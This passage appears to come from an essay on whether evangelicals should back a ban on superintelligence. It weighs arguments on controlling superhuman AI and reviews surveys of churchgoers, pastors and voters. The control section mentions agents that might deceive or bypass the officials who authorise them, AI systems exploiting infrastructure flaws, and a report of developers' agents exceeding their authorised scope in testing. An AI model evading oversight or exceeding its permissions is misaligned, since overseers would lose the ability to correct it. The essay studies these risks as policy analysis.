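The better objection to building an uncontrollable machine is that holding someone accountable for a disaster doesn't prevent it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, the attempt to prevent failures, from oversight, which often involves detecting and remedying them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that when nobody can reverse a decision, people have meaningful control only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

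Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls off. Being ready to answer for a fall is not enough. A Christian could replace the second premise with a similar rule, that nobody may build what could do irreparable harm unless someone can stop it. The argument for a ban then works, but it relies on the duty to protect one's neighbour as well as on accountability. Southern Baptists would find that duty hard to reject, since Article 11 lists protecting people from harm among the basic purposes of government.

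### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

In *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives the most developed case for the third premise. He says people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that people could not do all this with a superintelligence.

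Aguirre first argues that control is a contest, which people would lose to something faster and more strategic than themselves. This assumes that the machine's goals differ from its makers'. His second argument, which doesn't depend on that assumption, compares humanity to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her growing company, so that she lives through about a week while the company lives through a year. Even if every employee were loyal, she could not follow what they were doing, and most of her orders would arrive too late to matter. Finally, he argues that competition and the profit from delegating work will keep companies from building strong controls, even if such controls are possible.

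The comparison with the slow executive is the most useful part for evangelicals because it separates control from what researchers call alignment, meaning that a machine's aims match human interests. Even a perfectly benevolent machine could leave no human in charge. That might be acceptable to someone who only wants to survive, but not to someone who believes God gave governing authority to humans alone.

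Roman Yampolskiy argues for a more absolute conclusion. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down his reasoning from a podcast interview. He compares controlling superintelligence permanently to building a perpetual motion machine, because it would take the most complex software ever written, running without bugs for a century or more. The paper labels this comparison a matter of definition. It is the weak point of his argument because he defines control as a guarantee that never fails, and people don't have that guarantee for aircraft or reactors either. He replies that a disaster threatening everyone allows no second chance. That is a reason to demand a very low risk, but it doesn't show that achieving one is impossible.

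On the other side, Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that people can contain even a superintelligent agent by limiting what it may do and know. His main point is that inventing something in the physical world takes experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

He tests this with a simulation in which agents search a pool of hypotheses. An agent's intelligence is the probability, β, that it picks the most promising one. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the pool is useful, the chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)r. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 makes a useful pick 91% of the time and an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the superintelligent agent advances nearly five times as fast. The advantage grows as useful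 hypotheses become rarer, but it can never be more than ninefold, the ratio of the two intelligence levels.

Luuk then adds chokepoints, which are steps an agent must wait for authorisation to take. They cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in a purely digital setting. Slow experiments delay even an agent that always chooses perfectly, which needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one.

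If Luuk is right, Southern Baptists have been asking for roughly the right thing, since they limit the authority people may give AI, not its intelligence. But his simulated agent waits out each delay, whereas a real one might deceive or bypass the official who grants permission, which is what worries Aguirre most. Luuk accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure if it had enough knowledge and access, and that his bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital work. The ceiling of nine also depends on the numbers he chose. It rises to a thousand when the comparison is with an agent that picks almost at random, and nobody knows which comparison is closer to that between a person and a superintelligence.

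Aguirre also concedes that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if engineers used formally verified systems (systems with mathematical proofs about their behaviour) and extended their abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how companies now work. Even on his account, then, the third premise holds for the present course of development but perhaps not for every possible one, so it is a better argument for waiting than for never building superintelligence.

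How hard the problem is also depends on what people want the machine to do.

### An adviser whose every proposal a person approves

Suppose a superhuman system advises a health minister to vaccinate the whole population against a disease that has not yet appeared, and supports the proposal with thousands of pages that no expert can follow. The minister signs the proposal, which could not take effect without her signature.

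Under the 2019 statement, the minister has done nothing wrong. Its signers welcome AI that informs moral decisions, and they don't say whether the person deciding must understand the advice. Wood is stricter here than he is about weapons. He uses the term "will-offloading" to describe systems that lead people to hand their judgement to a machine, and says that people who simply defer to such a system do not meaningfully control anything, even if they make every final choice. Hearing the machine's recommendation before she has formed a view of her own makes the minister's case worse.

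Approval without understanding can still be worth something. A patient who consents to heart surgery usually can't judge the surgeon's plan, but she can ask about his record and get a second opinion. The minister could similarly order a trial on volunteers, then vaccinate one town and wait. Checking a proposal is often much easier than inventing it. If she can check it in small steps and stop when something goes wrong, she keeps real control over a plan she could never have produced.

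Other proposals can't be tested first. If the adviser recommends releasing an organism that will spread through the wild, the minister can only trust the adviser or refuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI systems owe people the loyalty and openness of a professional adviser, obtain informed consent for important decisions, and help people forecast long-term consequences. Forecasts would help, but the minister would still have to trust whichever machine made them. She may also not know what to ask for. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that it would be hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to obey.

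When the minister signs, she becomes accountable for trusting the adviser. A court could ask whether she tested it, whom she consulted and why she didn't wait. Holding her accountable for a flaw in the vaccine that no human could have found would be much less reasonable. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the person in control must be able to detect a serious problem and to challenge, stop and reverse a decision. The minister can stop the plan but can't tell when she should. A rule that she may approve only what people can check or undo would deal with most of the danger without forbidding anyone to build the adviser.

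### An agent that acts alone

Suppose a government uses a superhuman agent to defend the power grid against cyberattacks. The agent acts within thousandths of a second, so nobody can approve each step. Officials can only set limits beforehand, as Wood's commander does. The agent may access only the grid's own computers, and it shuts down every night unless someone renews its permission.

If the limits hold, officials can answer for them. It is doubtful that they would hold, because they are software, and this agent is better than anyone at finding flaws in software. It also works in the digital setting, where Luuk thinks containment is weakest. He recommends putting "physics in the loop", which here could mean switches that only a person can move by hand, though these would also slow the defence.

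The case for a ban is strongest where the harm would be irreparable. A failure could cut power to every hospital in the country, and prosecuting the officials afterwards would not bring back the patients who died. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in 2026 developers' own agents went beyond their authorised scope while still in training or testing. A rule against irreparable harm therefore has to restrict some development as well as release, at least for agents that could break out of the laboratory.

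Someone who asks only for accountability has no such reason to stop, as long as officials accept the blame for what the agent does.

### A system that governs

A final case is a country whose parliament lets a superhuman system set taxes, sentence offenders and direct the police. Crime falls, and most citizens are pleased. The first premise alone rules out this arrangement, however well the system works and however easily parliament could switch it off, but the premise doesn't forbid building the system for other work.

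But authority can pass to a machine without any vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give control to AI "one delegation at a time" rather than having it taken from them. Rapid technological change would add to the pressure to delegate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks readers to imagine living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act quickly. A parliament in that position might defer to AI, like the parole board that always follows its software.

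If that slide is inevitable once a superintelligence exists, Article 11 becomes a reason not to build one. The argument from dominion rests on the same prediction, which is far from certain. People sometimes slow fast systems down on purpose. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices move past a preset level, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. A parliament could require a month's delay before any proposal from the system took effect. It is much less clear whether it would keep the delay while a rival country went without one.

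### What would settle each premise

Evangelicals already accept that people may not cede accountability or governing authority to AI. They haven't settled whether building a machine that nobody can stop counts as doing so. No experiment will answer this question, because it is about doctrine. The messengers of the Southern Baptist Convention could state a view in a single resolution. If they decided that building such a machine does cede accountability or authority, they would be committed to opposing superintelligence for as long as nobody could control it.

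Anyone defending the claim that people can answer only for what they control would need a case in which someone knowingly releases an uncontrollable thing and still isn't to blame for the harm. It's hard to think of one. The rule against irreparable harm is more promising, but people accept a small risk of such harm whenever they build a dam above a town. Evangelicals who adopt the rule would have to say how much risk is too much, and who may accept it on behalf of everyone else.

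Evidence can help most with the third premise, which concerns whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Developers could build systems that are superhuman at one kind of work and let independent testers check Aguirre's five requirements while each system had something to gain by resisting. If people kept control as the systems grew more capable, that would be strong evidence against the premise, while repeated failures would support it. Neither result would be conclusive, because findings from these systems might not apply to a superintelligence. Mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour would be better evidence if their assumptions held outside the laboratory. A proof that control is impossible would turn the third premise into an argument for never building a superintelligence, but nobody has yet produced one that most researchers accept.

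## What surveys show about ordinary evangelicals

No known survey has asked evangelicals whether anyone should build superintelligence. Pollsters have asked churchgoers about AI in sermons and in their spiritual lives, and have asked Americans in general about superhuman AI, but nobody appears to have published evangelicals' answers to the latter separately. There is therefore only indirect evidence of whether evangelical leaders represent their members' views on this subject.

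### Lifeway's churchgoers and pastors

Lifeway Research, which belongs to the Southern Baptist Convention's publishing arm, surveyed churchgoers and pastors in September 2025 and published the results the following April. *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on an online survey, held from 2 to 7 September, of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least once a month. The margin of error is 3.2 points. Of these churchgoers, 61% agreed with the sentence "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", about half of them strongly.

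Lifeway identified evangelicals using the four-statement belief test it had developed with the NAE. Of those who passed, 67% were concerned about AI's effect on Christianity, compared with 55% of the others. This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that evangelical belief goes with more worry about AI. But people who care more about Christianity will naturally worry more about anything that might affect it. Someone could agree with the survey statement because chatbots misquote the Bible, yet have no opinion on superintelligence. Someone else could disagree because he trusts God to protect the church, and still fear what AI might do to the power grid.

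The churchgoers split almost evenly on whether a pastor may use AI to prepare sermons, with 44% seeing nothing wrong with it and 43% disagreeing. Those with evangelical beliefs were less accepting than the rest (40% compared with 49%). Only 42% of churchgoers said they would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI, including 51% of Black churchgoers and 39% of white churchgoers.

Lifeway Research's *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,003 senior pastors, drawn at random from a list of all Protestant churches and interviewed between 2 and 24 September. Ten percent used AI regularly for ministry and another 32% were experimenting with it. Eighteen percent were waiting for better examples, 18% were intentionally avoiding it and 20% were ignoring it.

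Southern Baptist messengers resolved in 2023 to engage AI without "fearful rejection". In a Lifeway survey two years later, 20% of Baptist pastors said they were avoiding AI in their ministry and 22% said they were ignoring it, though the survey's Baptists included pastors from outside the Southern Baptist Convention. A pastor who keeps AI out of his sermons may still have no objection to hospitals using it.

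Lifeway asked the pastors which of several concerns they had about AI tools for ministry. The most common was that AI makes errors people must correct (84%). Just over half chose "God has always shared his Word through people, and AI isn't a person", including 58% of evangelical pastors and 51% of mainline ones. Lifeway let the pastors label themselves evangelical or mainline, so these evangelicals are defined differently from the churchgoers who passed the belief test.

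Lifeway's Scott McConnell, quoted in Religion Unplugged's *Young Urban Pastors More Likely To Use AI*, said that pastors' highest concerns "are tied to how trustworthy AI's information is". That is true of the concerns Lifeway listed, but they were all about ministry, and pastors could not select a fear that AI would escape human control.

### Barna's practising Christians

Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors that December, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God but use it*. Barna's partner was Gloo, which sells AI tools to churches.

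In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 48% of practising Christians say they would trust AI with their spiritual growth. Yet 83% worry that AI will misinterpret scripture, and 72% that it will replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. Barna concludes that Christians "have not made up their minds about AI".

"Practising Christians" is a much broader category than evangelicals, because it includes Catholics and mainline Protestants. Barna did not apply its nine-condition test for evangelicals to these headline figures.

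Barna also found that practising Christians use AI more often than most Americans. Two years earlier, an American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults had found them more sceptical of AI than the general public, according to Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence*. They may have become less sceptical in between, or they may use AI despite distrusting it.

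Only 13% of pastors told Barna that they don't use AI at all, while Lifeway found that 56% were non-users. Lifeway asked only about ministry, so a pastor who uses a chatbot just to plan his holiday counts as a user for Barna but probably not for Lifeway. Lifeway also surveyed more pastors and drew its sample from a list of all churches. When two firms' results differ this much on whether pastors use AI, a single poll on a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence deserves caution.

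### The Future of Life Institute's national poll

The best-known survey figures on superhuman AI come from the Future of Life Institute, which published them on 19 October 2025, three days before launching its call for a prohibition. The firm Bryson Gillette had surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 64% of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 30% chose "never", which leaves about 34% for "not yet". Sixteen percent wanted development to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

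Nearly a third of American adults said superhuman AI should never be built, a position no evangelical denomination or agency is known to hold. The pollsters didn't ask whether they would change their minds if scientists proved that people could control such an AI, so some may have meant only that they dislike the idea.

In a separate question, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed it. Respondents could support several approaches, and some supported contradictory ones. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

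Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents promise enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that the step up from expert-level AI might take only weeks. Although the description covers both sides, it might well make someone who had never thought about superintelligence cautious. Opposition was stronger among people who knew more about current AI (72%) than among those who knew least (49%), so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the opposition.

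The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) suggests that a ban is less popular when people have an alternative. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 and paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each. Voters preferred required safeguards both to a ban and to no regulation. Some of the Americans who told the Future of Life Institute "not until it is safe" may have wanted only safety tests, without a prohibition.

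The Future of Life Institute broke its results down by party, age, sex, income and education, but not by religion. Evangelicals' views can't be inferred from the national result, in which 64% opposed development. Evangelicals are 23% of adults under Pew's broad definition, so all of the opposition could have come from the other 77%.

### Religion or party

Evangelicals vote heavily Republican, so an apparent effect of their faith may be an effect of their politics. Republicans are not unusually relaxed about AI. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Pew put the figure for all adults at 52% in June 2026. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, however, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably.

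One poll on AI reports results for evangelicals as a group. Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed 1,067 likely voters between 30 April and 4 May 2025. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence*, 189 of them chose "Evangelical Christian" as the best description of their faith, with "Protestant" offered as a separate choice.

| Position | Evangelicals | All voters | Republicans | Trump voters |
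|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 69% | 72% | 70% | 72% |
| Very concerned | 34% | 31% | 28% | 29% |
| Support a law requiring AI to protect constitutional rights | 78% | 77% | 80% | 78% |
| Expect AI to control individuals more than empower them | 45% | 42% | 43% | 43% |
| Would give AI personal data to help cure diseases and solve other problems | 51% | 51% | 58% | 55% |
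| Would tax technology companies to fund a basic income if AI destroys jobs | 64% | 62% | 55% | 58% |

The sample included only 189 evangelicals, so the margin of error on their figures is about seven points. None of their differences from voters as a whole is larger than that. Their nine-point gap with Republicans over a basic income is the most interesting, because some evangelical leaders worry about a world without work. However, that gap could also be due to chance.

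A rough calculation suggests that religion added nothing to these evangelicals' concern about AI beyond what their politics would predict. Of these evangelicals, 69% had voted for Trump, 25% for Harris, and 5% had not voted. If they were as concerned about AI as all respondents who voted the same way, a little over 71% would be concerned. The actual figure was 69%. This is a weak test because the evangelicals are also counted among the Trump and Harris voters. "Concerned about AI" could also mean anything from lost jobs to extinction.

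Party loyalty can also change how people answer. *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans on 7 May 2026. In it, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported a White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety. When the question didn't call safety testing a White House policy, both groups supported it equally. If a poll found evangelicals unusually keen on Trump's vetting plan, much of that support might reflect enthusiasm for Trump.

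Party affiliation might make evangelicals more willing than other Americans to build superhuman AI, but probably not by much. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 47% of the people who wanted development to go ahead were Republicans. Those Republicans made up 7% to 8% of all adults. If about a third of the sample was Republican, fewer than one in four Republicans wanted development to go ahead.

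Three other AI polls don't report evangelicals' answers separately. The Marist Poll (2025), which surveyed 1,542 adults, has no religious breakdown, although the Marist Poll (2026), a political survey, lists white evangelicals as a group. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides its 1,320 respondents by party, age and use of AI. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) has columns for race, education and the 2024 vote, among others, but none for religion.

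### How far leaders and members agree

Judging by the Brentwood Statement and Lifeway's survey, leaders and churchgoers both worry about what AI will do to the church. But Lifeway is a church publisher, and the agreement partly reflects what it chose to ask about.

Many ordinary evangelicals probably also agree that companies should be held responsible for what their AI does. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, concentrated in six states. Nationally, 69% wanted to hold a company liable if its AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was generally about the same or a little higher in the six states, which include Tennessee and Kentucky. Those two states have many evangelicals, but state averages don't show how evangelicals in particular answered, so this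 is only weak evidence of their views. People who want companies held liable for disasters may also want a ban on superhuman AI.

It is much harder to say whether members would follow Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim in supporting a conditional prohibition. If evangelicals think about superhuman AI as other Americans do, about a third would choose "not yet" and nearly another third "never", which would make their leaders more permissive than a large part of their membership. The similarity in the Rasmussen poll makes that assumption a reasonable guess. But evangelicals might differ on superintelligence, because more of them may trust God to prevent a catastrophe or doubt that machines can have minds.

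Race might matter too. Black adults made up 24% of the people who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead, which is more than their share of all adults. In Lifeway's survey, only 6% of black pastors were ignoring AI, compared with 20% of white pastors. Neither result shows what black evangelicals think about superintelligence, but a pollster who counts only white evangelicals could find more opposition to it than one who counts everyone with evangelical beliefs.

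### The question nobody has asked

A pollster could fill the gap with one question. After explaining that some companies want to build AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, the interviewer would ask which view comes closest to the respondent's own:

- Nobody should ever build it, even if scientists agreed that people could control it.
- Nobody should build it until scientists broadly agree that people can control it and the public wants it.
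- Companies may build it now, as long as the law makes them answer for any harm.
- Companies may build it now under the laws that already apply to everyone.
- Not sure.

These options separate people who want accountability from people who want a ban, which the published polls don't do. Anyone who picks the first option should also be asked whether proof of safety would change their mind, because "never" is easy to say. It would help to ask whether they think such a machine is possible, since someone who thinks it isn't may support a ban simply because they would give up nothing.

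The pollster should use both the four-statement test and self-description to identify evangelicals, and should record race, party and church attendance. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference between evangelical Republicans and other Republicans would take about 400 people in each group. A first estimate for evangelicals as a whole would need far fewer. A national sample of 2,000 adults, the size of the Future of Life Institute's, should include about 300 people who pass the belief test, enough for a margin of error of about six points.
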